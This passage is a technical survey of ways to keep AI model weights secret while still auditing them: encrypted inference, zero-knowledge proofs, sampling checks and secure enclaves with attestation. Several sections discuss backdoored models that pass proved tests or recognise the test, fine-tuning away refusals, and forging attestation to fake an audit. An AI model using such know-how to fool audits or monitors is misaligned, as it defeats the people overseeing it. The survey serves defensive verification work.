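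Generating an answer takes longer because the model has to run again for every token. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) needed just under 100 seconds per token with Llama 3 8B. *ROSETTA* was 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as *Cachemir*. In January 2026, Park, Park and colleagues reported 33 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B on eight processors in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. They encrypted only the last 128 of up to 4,096 input tokens, assuming the rest of the prompt wasn't sensitive. Slides from a later conference talk by Park and colleagues give 15 seconds for the first token and one second for each token after that, on eight newer processors.

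At one second per token, a model would be slow but usable for a short clinical answer. That speed would also make black-box testing feasible. Ten thousand answers of 100 tokens each would take about 12 days, compared with more than a year at 33 seconds per token.

But all these language-model systems kept the weights readable on the server, so their speeds don't apply to a model handed over in encrypted form. With encrypted weights, almost every multiplication would involve two ciphertexts, and Lim and colleagues list such multiplications among the operations that take the most computation after bootstrapping. Memory would also be a problem. Jayashankar and colleagues calculated that Llama 3 8B needs 112 terabytes once its weights are in the form that CKKS requires. They reduced this about a hundredfold by using regular patterns in the prepared weights, but encrypted weights look random,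 so the same compression probably wouldn't work on them. The memory problem would also be larger for the European hospital's Qwen model, which has about 30 times as many weights as Llama 3 8B.

The slowness also provides some protection against tampering. If removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning takes ten minutes on readable weights, it would take about 69 days if encryption made it 10,000 times slower. That protection would shrink as encrypted computing became faster.

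### The lattice results of November 2026

Both CKKS and TFHE would fail if someone found a practical way to solve the lattice problems behind them. CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, a version of the learning with errors (LWE) problem that uses lattices with a regular algebraic pattern, which makes encryption faster and keys smaller. TFHE relies mainly on standard LWE, which lacks that pattern, but its bootstrapping also uses Ring-LWE.

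On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results about lattices that it had found with Claude. The most important is an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain structured problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE, much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concludes that Ring-LWE is no longer considered hard for quantum computers, while the unstructured version apparently still is.

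The size of a structured lattice depends on a number n, called the degree of its ring. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, the new algorithm takes about

n^(c · log n)

steps, where c is a constant. If c were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, this would be 2⁶⁴ steps for n = 256 and 2⁸¹ for n = 512. With an exponential attack, doubling n would square the cost, from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹²⁸. Larger keys therefore add much less security against the new algorithm.

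At present sizes, the attack would need far more computation than this simple formula suggests. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of NIST's main lattice standards. Older attacks on those standards need much less computation, and even they are far from practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also finds no practical attack and advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now.

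Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG adds that some of the other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. It also mentions separate work, based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that produced attacks ordinary computers can run on structured lattices. Those attacks take only slightly less than exponential time.

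Improvements to the quantum algorithm may threaten homomorphic encryption more than they threaten NIST's standards. The standards use rings of degree 256 to 1,024, whereas recent CKKS systems use 32,768 or 65,536, and the algorithm's advantage grows with the degree. This is an inference, since CIRG estimated the resources an attack would need only for NIST's standards. Moving to unstructured lattices would avoid the problem, but CKKS relies on its ring to process thousands of numbers at once, so the change would probably make encrypted models much slower.

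The hospital network could protect its questions by switching to a stronger scheme as soon as an attack looked likely. Switching wouldn't help a developer that had already handed over encrypted weights, because the old copies would stay exposed to later attacks, as with an obfuscated model. Encryption that is safe in 2026 may be enough for a model that will be obsolete in five years, but not for one containing information about pathogens that would still be dangerous decades later.

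On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, but they said the flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The announcement therefore gives no particular reason to doubt homomorphic encryption. The signatures that protect a model during download could be a more likely concern if they use older methods. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

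## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

A recipient who can't read a model's weights may still be able to verify claims about them. The clinical developer could keep its weights secret and send the hospital network a mathematical proof that the model scored, say, 97% on a test the network chose. The network could check the proof itself, without trusting the developer or an outside auditor. Researchers have produced such proofs for a language model with 400 billion weights, although each proof covers only the specific claim it was produced to verify.

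### Commitments

Before a developer can prove anything about a model, it has to fix which model it means. It can combine the weights with a long random number, hash the result and publish the hash, a short value called a commitment. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the two properties a commitment needs. Binding means that the developer can't later produce different weights that match the commitment. Hiding means that the commitment reveals nothing about the weights. Without the random number, anyone who suspected that the developer had copied a public model could hash that model and compare the result with the published hash.

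### A proof about one hidden neuron

The neuron in the encryption example had weights (3, −2) and gave 4 for the input (2, 1). The developer can prove that the output is correct without revealing the weights. In this toy version, all numbers wrap round to zero at 1,009. The commitments are of a type that anyone can combine, so the network can compute a commitment to a + 7b from the commitments to a and b.

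1. The developer, which has already committed to the weights, picks two random numbers as a mask, say (500, 321). It commits to the mask and announces the output the neuron would give with the mask as its weights: 500 × 2 + 321 × 1 = 1,321, which wraps round to 312.
2. The network picks a random number, say 7, and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer multiplies the weights by 7, adds the mask and reveals the result, (521, 307).
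4. The network checks that this pair matches the combined commitments. It then computes 521 × 2 + 307 × 1 = 1,349, which wraps round to 340, and compares this with 312 + 7 × 4 = 340.

If the developer had falsely claimed an output of 5, it would have passed the last check only by guessing the network's number in advance, a chance of one in 1,009. Ten repetitions would reduce that chance to less than 10⁻³⁰.

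The revealed pair contains no information about the weights, because the mask makes every possible pair equally likely. The network could have written a convincing record of the exchange alone, by choosing the pair and the 7 first and working backwards to 312, so it learns nothing about the weights from the real record.

A zero-knowledge proof system has to provide three guarantees. Completeness means that an honest developer can prove any true statement. Soundness means that a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and it usually depends on the assumption that some computational problem is hard to solve. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. In most systems, the developer computes the random challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the finished proof later without taking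 part in producing it.

### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended such proofs to both a model's training and later questions about it. Its protocol, ZkAudit, has five steps.

1. The developer commits to every training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order.
2. A public source of random numbers determines the order in which training will use the examples.
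3. The developer trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model, and proves that it computed every update correctly.
4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. A user proposes an audit question as a function F of the data and weights. The developer computes F, publishes the answer, and proves that it used the committed data and weights.

The architecture, the function F and its output stay public. A user could propose an F that outputs the training data, so the developer must be free to refuse.

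Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On three image datasets, the resulting models were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than models trained normally.

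The researchers demonstrated four kinds of audit. A censorship audit estimated where a film ranked among the others, to see whether the recommender was suppressing it. An estimate within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and one within 1 point cost $10.59. A copyright audit compared 1,020 training images with a rights holder's image for $108, and a check of a dataset's demographic make-up would cost the same. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how recommendations would change if the training had been different, which required training the model twice. The costs of proving whole training runs are estimates, because the researchers ran the training but did not generate every proof.

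### Proofs for language models

Proofs about language models have become much faster since 2024, but proofs of training lag behind proofs of single answers. The table gives the largest model for each of four systems.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Proving time | Does the proof hide the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through the model | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for commitments | Yes |
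| Sable (2026) | A whole answer | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | By default, one token of an answer | 400.7 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 inputs of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| zkLoRA (2025) | One fine-tuning step on one example | 13 billion | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | Yes |

The zkLLM times come from *DiFR* (2025). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve as a way for users to check that an answer came from the model they were promised. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes FlashProve's test on Llama 4 Maverick, which ran on one high-end processor. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally needs to process the same input.

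Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of an answer, but about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so he recommends it for open-weight models. Larger models have had only partial tests. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run on a model with 70 billion weights, using proofs of randomly sampled layers. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, adapted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, but timed only separate components. One matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, or about 57 hours.

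Most of these proofs apply to a modified model, because proof systems work with whole numbers and developers replace the model's usual arithmetic with an integer approximation. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The hospital's doctors would have to use the integer version for the proofs to apply to the answers they saw.

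Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. But at its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Changing the name of one drug would fall well within that limit. Stricter settings need more samples and take longer.

These inference systems are also designed for a developer who runs the model, but the hospital network can't send patient records outside. A proof of test results would suit the network better, because the developer could produce it once, before handing over a locked copy. The network would then need evidence that the locked copy contained the committed weights, either from another proof or from an enclave's signed report (attestation).

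*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for proving test results. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so it can't train the model to pass. The developer then proves the score. The developer does see the questions, so the network would need new ones for the next version.

Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token input. They added up measurements of separate operations on synthetic data instead of timing a complete proof. At that rate, 10,000 clinical questions of the same length would take about 15 days on one processor, which might be acceptable for an audit done once per version.

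Training is much harder to prove, because it repeats a more complicated computation many times. If every step took as long as the largest one that Liao and colleagues measured, proving 10,000 steps would take 93 days, with only one example per step. Their method trains only a small adapter and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving adapter training takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps. None of these systems has proved the training of a large language model from scratch.

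### A cheaper check by sampling

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) proposed AFTUNE, which replaces most of the proving with spot checks. It is meant for a client who supplies data and pays a provider to fine-tune a secret model. The hospital network might use it if the developer fine-tuned the clinical model on data the network was allowed to share.

AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The provider trains at nearly normal speed, saving the weights, internal activity and gradients at the edges of each block and sending their hashes to the client. After training, the client chooses some blocks at random. A secure enclave on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and checks that the results match the saved values, allowing for small rounding differences. The client never sees the weights.

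For a model with 14 billion weights, this added 11% to 28% to the training time, and checking a block took 30 to 122 seconds. The saved values filled 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

The savings come at the cost of certainty. If a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten, the probability of catching it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the provider tampers with only one block, the probability of catching it is 1%. But AFTUNE is good at catching a provider that skips much of the work. In one configuration, checking 5% of the blocks would give a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. Replacing some of the client's data with malicious examples is also fairly easy to catch, because the client can concentrate its checks on the blocks where data enters the model.

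A rogue employee who edited some of the weights at a single step would be harder to catch. Jin and colleagues calculate that if the edit affected 10% of the weights, checking half the blocks would find it only 50% to 75% of the time, depending on the block size. The client could check every block, but would lose much of the benefit of checking only a sample.

AFTUNE can also check answers by treating each one as a single step. But with the 16-bit numbers that language models commonly use, the rounding differences it allows for were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's internal activity. Jin and colleagues recommend using at least 32-bit numbers for checking answers.

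The method also assumes the base model can be trusted. If that model already had a backdoor, the provider could fine-tune it exactly as agreed and pass every check.

### Why a proved score may not mean a safe model

A proof prevents the developer from lying about a test result, but it doesn't improve the test. The developer could still produce a valid proof of a perfect score for a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger, or for one that recognises the test. Liang and colleagues warn that their certificates are not "a broader guarantee about a model's safety".

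The audit question can, however, go beyond a list of prompts. In ZkAudit, F can use the weights and the training data, so in principle the developer could run Microsoft's sleeper-agent scanner on the hidden weights and prove whether it flagged the model. The recipient of an obfuscated model doesn't have this option. If the network chose the scanner after the developer had committed to the weights, the developer could not adapt the model to that choice. But the scanner runs the model many times, so proving its result could take far more computation than proving one answer, and none of the systems described here has done this for a language model.

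Proofs can also establish facts about a model's structure. Dahlem and Vieira prove that an adapter reads its input only through channels a safety monitor can observe. The proof covers all inputs, including ones that no tester would try, but its value depends on the monitor recognising dangerous behaviour.

As with an encrypted model, an auditor can't freely follow up unexpected clues. Someone who could read the training data might notice hundreds of documents praising one drug manufacturer and decide to test the model on that company's products. With ZkAudit, the auditor would have to suspect something like this before knowing what to ask. Each further question would also require the developer's consent and another proof.

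### What a proof of training leaves open

A proof of the entire training run would rule out some backdoors. If a rogue employee edited the finished weights, the weights would no longer match the commitment in the proof. The developer also couldn't secretly train the model on examples outside the committed dataset. This would strongly protect the hospital network against tampering between training and delivery.

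The committed dataset could still contain poisoned examples. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that ZkAudit doesn't protect against these, because a commitment shows only that the data haven't changed. The network could ask for a search of the data with a proof of the result, perhaps for every document that recommends a particular company's drugs. A search for an unknown trigger would be much harder to specify.

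The random choices made in training also need checking, since a backdoor can enter through them. ZkAudit takes the order of the examples from a public random source so that the developer can't choose a harmful order. Random starting weights need to come from a trustworthy source too. If training starts from a public model instead, that model may already have a backdoor, and the network would need a proof of that model's training or some other reason to trust it.

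Someone also has to examine the training code, because a developer could write a training objective that rewards recommendations for one manufacturer's drugs, follow it exactly, and prove every update correct. Even with sound code, clean data and fair random numbers, a model can learn a dangerous shortcut that nobody planted, and the proof of its training would still be valid.

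## Secure enclaves and audits run inside them

A secure enclave can do much of what a zero-knowledge proof does with a tiny fraction of the computation, provided that both sides trust the hardware. The clinical developer could give the hospital network an encrypted model that only an enclave on the network's own computers can decrypt. The network's doctors could use the model, but nobody there could read or change it. An auditor could also examine the weights inside an enclave without taking a copy.

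### How an enclave shuts out the machine's owner

The operator of a computer can normally read everything in its memory, including the weights of a running model. AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the main enclave technologies, prevents this for a whole virtual machine (a computer imitated in software). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small security processor on the chip creates a separate encryption key for each protected machine. The chip encrypts data before sending it to main memory and decrypts it when it returns, so the operator's software sees only scrambled data. The hardware also records which virtual machine owns each block of memory, called a page. The enclave detects if the operator's software swaps a page or puts back an old version, but the operator can still switch the machine off.

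Isolation alone would not tell the developer what was running in the enclave. The owner could load a program that decrypted the model and saved it to disk. Attestation deals with this by recording the code as it loads. The security processor keeps a running hash, called the measurement, and updates it for every page that it loads at start-up:

new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement, hash of the page, the page's address, type and permissions).

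Changing one byte, or loading the pages in a different order, changes the final measurement.

The enclave can then request an attestation report, which contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware, and 64 bytes that the enclave's own code sets. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD fused into that chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for whoever receives a report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement must match that of approved code, and the report must contain a random number that the checker has just supplied, which rules out an old report.

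The measurement covers only what the enclave loads at start-up. A model's weights arrive later, so the approved code has to hash them and put the hash in the 64 bytes. A valid report shows only which code and files are in the enclave, not whether they are safe. Asad and colleagues point out that a program with a backdoor gets a measurement like any other.

### Graphics processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which early enclaves did not cover. Nvidia's H100 was the first commercial GPU with enclave support, and its enclave works only with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two chips agree on keys and encrypt the data that travel between them, because the owner could tap the connection. The GPU processes unencrypted data inside its own package, where reaching the data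 would take difficult physical work that could easily destroy the chip. The GPU also has its own fused key and signs its own attestation report.

Much of Nvidia's system is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from patents, partly open software and experiments. On their test machine, enclave protection worked for only one GPU at a time, with 80 gigabytes of memory. The European hospital's Qwen model would fill about 470 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would need at least six such GPUs. Nvidia has since developed support for protecting several GPUs at once.

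### Handing over a sealed model

The developer and the hospital network could proceed in six steps.

1. They agree on the code that will run the model. Each side builds it from source and works out the measurement it should have.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the network the encrypted file.
3. The network starts an enclave with the agreed code on its own machine. The enclave creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and puts a hash of the public one in its attestation report.
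4. The developer checks the reports from the processor and the GPU. If they match the agreed code, it encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights, compares their hash with that of the version an auditor examined, and stops if the two differ.
6. Doctors send questions to the enclave and receive readable answers.

If the hardware works as intended, this model is tamper-proof in all four senses. It has integrity and confidentiality. Nobody can fine-tune away its refusals, because the agreed code has no way to change the weights, and the code can include filters that a thief cannot switch off. The developer also keeps some control, since the enclave loses the decryption key when it shuts down and has to get it from the developer again. Unlike a model under homomorphic encryption, the sealed model needs a connection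 to the developer only at start-up.

The network also benefits, because it knows which weights produce its answers and has checked that the agreed code doesn't send patient records to the developer. If it wants to adapt the model, the agreed code could include a function that fine-tunes the model, then tests its refusals and discards the new weights if they fail. This is an inference from how enclaves work, and a careful attacker might find training data that weakens the model without making it fail the test.

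Companies already use enclaves to run language models. Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing service runs them in an Intel enclave, according to Bicakci, and publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. Anthropic has published a design for a similar service. These cloud services mainly protect customers' data from the company that owns the machines, whereas the hospital's enclave would have to protect the developer's weights from a customer that owns the machine.

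*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, cites a slowdown of less than 5% for GPU enclaves, whereas homomorphic encryption makes a language model roughly 10,000 times slower.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* describes how an enclave could test a secret model with secret questions. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The developer may compress the model in an enclave, which signs a statement linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. A new enclave then starts for the audit and attests to its own code. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so neither the test code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the enclave. It releases only one overall result, signed together with the hashes of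 the model, code and questions, and publishes the signed statement in a public log.

When a hospital later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave compares the hash of the model's weights with the one in the log and stops if they don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the question, the answer, the model and its audit result. If the model gave dangerous advice, the hospital could prove to a regulator that an audited model had produced it. Anyone can verify the signed statements without seeing the weights or the audit's test questions, but they can't judge whether the test questions were any good without seeing them.

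The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They compressed a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights to 4 bits per weight and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary machine that used the same number of processor cores, and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

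| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times instead compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU, and the researchers expect a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Even the prototype would be affordable for an occasional audit, since ten thousand answers of 100 tokens each would take about six days and cost $58.

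A weakness of the scheme is that a developer can present an audit of a compressed model as evidence about the full one. The hospital network shouldn't accept this if it fears a backdoor, because the two versions may respond differently to a trigger.

### Attesting to a model's history

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation from test results to most of a model's life, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning, compression and chat. For each operation, the enclave hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the hashes with the operation's name. The hospital network could follow a chain of these signed statements from a dataset to a fine-tuned model and then to a particular answer.

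Training data caused a difficulty because they are often too large for the enclave's protected memory. If they stay on an ordinary disk, the machine's owner could alter them after the enclave has checked them. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment training reads it, and multiplies the hashes together:

H = h(record₁, 1) × h(record₂, 2) × … × h(recordₙ, n).

The result is taken modulo a large prime number. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so training can read the records in random order and still produce the same H. Each hash includes the record's position in the dataset, so swapping two records' positions changes H.

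On an Intel enclave with an H100, attestation lengthened the fine-tuning of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 268.3 to 268.8 minutes when the data fitted in protected memory, and by less than four minutes when the data was on disk. By comparison, zkLoRA took about four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step on its largest model. Attestation adds proportionally more time to a single exchange, because the enclave has to hash all the weights first. It tripled the time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds in one test, but lengthened a chat session of 50 questions only from 227 to 256 seconds.

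These comparisons don't measure the slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline machine also ran as an enclave. The largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch had only 124 million weights, and they left training across many machines for later work. Nobody has yet attested to the full training of a leading model this way.

### Pilots with real evaluators

Trask and colleagues ran the first pilot in 2024. It involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on data its owners can't share. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test code using made-up versions of both. Anthropic and the institute reviewed and approved the code, then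 loaded the real files into an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time. The pilot did not hide the model's architecture from the researcher.

The 2026 pilot used a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators were AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from the Singapore institute. The enclaves kept the weights and prompts secret and also hid the model's responses from Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind (2026) says that contracts and rules against keeping logs had protected outside evaluators' prompts until then.

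The enclaves for this test ran on Google's own cloud, so the weights never left Google's buildings, and the evaluators had to trust Google not to attack its own hardware. The hospital's developer would instead have its weights on a machine in someone else's building.

In March 2026, CAISI, the US body that tested DeepSeek's models, agreed to research confidential evaluations with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). But both pilots only sent prompts and collected answers. They showed that each side could keep its secrets, but didn't test whether an auditor could look inside a model.

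### White-box audits in an enclave

An enclave can let an auditor do more than send prompts. In the 2024 pilot, the researcher could submit any Python code, and code that runs beside the weights can use gradients, record the model's internal activity or fine-tune a copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also expect such hardware to allow sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights.

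An enclave would also keep an altered audit copy from leaking. An auditor could remove the copy's refusals to find out what a thief would gain, and the copy would disappear when the enclave shut down. Chantasantitam and colleagues have shown that it is practical to fine-tune models with 4 to 8 billion weights in an enclave, although they weren't auditing the models.

Someone has to approve the auditor's code, because a dishonest auditor could write a program that outputs the weights. In Trask and colleagues' procedure for double-blind evaluations, both sides must review and approve the code, so the developer can block any test it dislikes. The party that hosts the enclave has no extra power except to turn it off. *Attestable Audits* gives the developer less say, since the auditor shares its code only with the regulator. The developer relies on the sandbox and the single result to protect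 its weights.

Limiting output might work better than reading every line of code. This is an inference from the size of large models, not a published audit method. If each audit could release at most one megabyte, a dishonest auditor would need 470,000 audits to extract the Qwen model's 470 gigabytes of weights. Within that limit, the auditor could change its questions freely and follow up unexpected clues, which is hard with zero-knowledge proofs or an encrypted model. An AI investigator like the one in *AuditBench* could work inside the enclave with full access to the weights and send out only a short written report. The limit would protect small secrets, such as architectural details, less well.

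The developer would probably want to check the report for such secrets before anyone else read it, and could use that check to suppress bad news. To discourage this, the enclave could publish a hash of the full report before the developer sees it. Outsiders would at least know if the developer withheld or edited the report.

### Whom both sides have to trust

According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP has to trust that AMD built the chip without a backdoor and keeps its master keys safe, that the code in the enclave is sound, and that whoever houses the running machine won't attack the hardware. In a cloud service, the host is usually a large company with a reputation to lose, but in the hospital example it is the hospital network, which the developer wants to lock out. The network's technicians can open the server, and so can a thief who steals it.

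Researchers have broken several enclave technologies since 2025. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) presents the last attack in the table and reviews earlier ones.

| Attack | What it compromised | Did it need physical access? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Protected memory on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | Yes |
| WireTap | Server versions of SGX, Intel's earlier enclave technology | Yes |
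| TEE.fail | The key that certifies attestation on Intel's TDX enclaves, and one of AMD's protections for encrypted memory | Yes |
| Root-secret extraction, May 2026 | The secret behind attestation on Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP | No, control of the machine's software was enough |

Physically tampering with the connection between processor and memory costs under $1,000, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to stop. AMD has nevertheless responded to some of them, adding a memory check at start-up after an earlier attack called BadRAM and including the result in attestation reports. Battering RAM avoids that check by interfering only after start-up.

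The extraction on Milan is worrying for a different reason. AMD had designed its signing keys so that a flaw in old firmware would stop mattering after an update. The secret for each firmware version is a hash of the secret for the next one:

k(v − 1) = Hash(k(v)).

Someone who breaks old firmware can work out the secrets of even older versions, but can't reverse the hash to get those of newer ones. The root secret is at the top of this chain, so anyone who extracts it can sign reports for every version, including a fully patched one.

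AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because their attack begins with a flaw that was already public. That doesn't help the hospital's developer, because a report that appears to come from a Milan processor with up-to-date firmware may be forged, and an update can't replace a secret that someone has already copied. The developer could insist on a newer processor, since Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan. Researchers have also found many flaws in AMD's enclaves that a machine's owner could exploit through software without forging reports. AMD has fixed these with updates, and a developer can refuse to send its key to a machine whose report shows old firmware.

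### What a forged report could do

A forged attestation report can harm both sides. An employee of the hospital network who extracted the signing key from one of its processors could write a program that posed as the agreed enclave. The developer would check the report, find nothing wrong and send the decryption key. The employee could then read the weights, and the developer could not recall them, just as it could not recall an open-weight release.

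A dishonest developer with an extracted key could also deceive the hospital network by signing a statement that a backdoored model had passed an audit that never took place. If the model ran on a cloud server, a forged report could hide the fact that a different program was reading the patients' records.

Someone who extracted a key from any processor of an accepted type could forge a report, unless the person checking it accepts only certain chips. AMD's reports normally identify the individual chip, so the developer could accept only processors it knew the hospitals owned, and the hospitals could accept audit results only from a machine in the auditor's custody. But some cloud providers use another kind of key that hides the chip's identity. AMD's reports are also signed with ECDSA, an older type of signature that would have to be replaced if the flaws announced in December 2026 affected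 it.

Who should keep the machine is harder to settle. The network is safest from forgery if it runs the model in its own building, but the developer's weights are safest if the model runs in the developer's building. A neutral data centre could protect both, but the privacy rules in the example require patient records to stay on the hospitals' own computers.

### Proposed remedies

Attestation normally shows what is running but not where. Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a signed statement from a second security chip that the data centre's operator has certified. This would stop someone who had extracted a processor's key at home from passing off that machine as one in a trusted data centre. The researchers built the system on Google Cloud machines with Intel enclaves. They assume that a large operator would lose more than it could gain by attacking its own hardware. The method doesn't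 yet work with AMD's enclaves because they don't record enough about what happens after start-up.

This remedy suits audits better than daily use in a hospital. An audit needs no patient records, so it could take place in a neutral data centre that both parties trust. The hospitals' own server would still be open to physical attack.

For that server, the developer would need hardware that resists tampering or reveals it. The developer could supply a sealed case that erases its keys if someone opens it, and send inspectors to check the seals. O'Gara and colleagues regard strong protection against tampering as essential but say it needs more research, especially against well-funded attackers. They also discuss chips that report their location. These could show that a thief had moved the server to another country, but not that an employee had opened it on site.

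*Attestable Audits* suggests repeating an audit on enclaves from different manufacturers. Suppose that each of two enclaves has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the other. An attacker could forge both results only 1% of the time. But the model and the questions would be in both enclaves, and the chance that at least one leaked them would rise to

1 − 0.9² = 19%.

Repeating the audit makes the result more trustworthy but also increases the risk of leaking secret model weights or test questions. Repeating it would suit an open-weight model tested with public questions, since neither the weights nor the questions are secret.

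The developer can also limit in advance what a thief would gain by breaking into the enclave. If the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, the thief would get a valuable commercial model but little help with making a pathogen.
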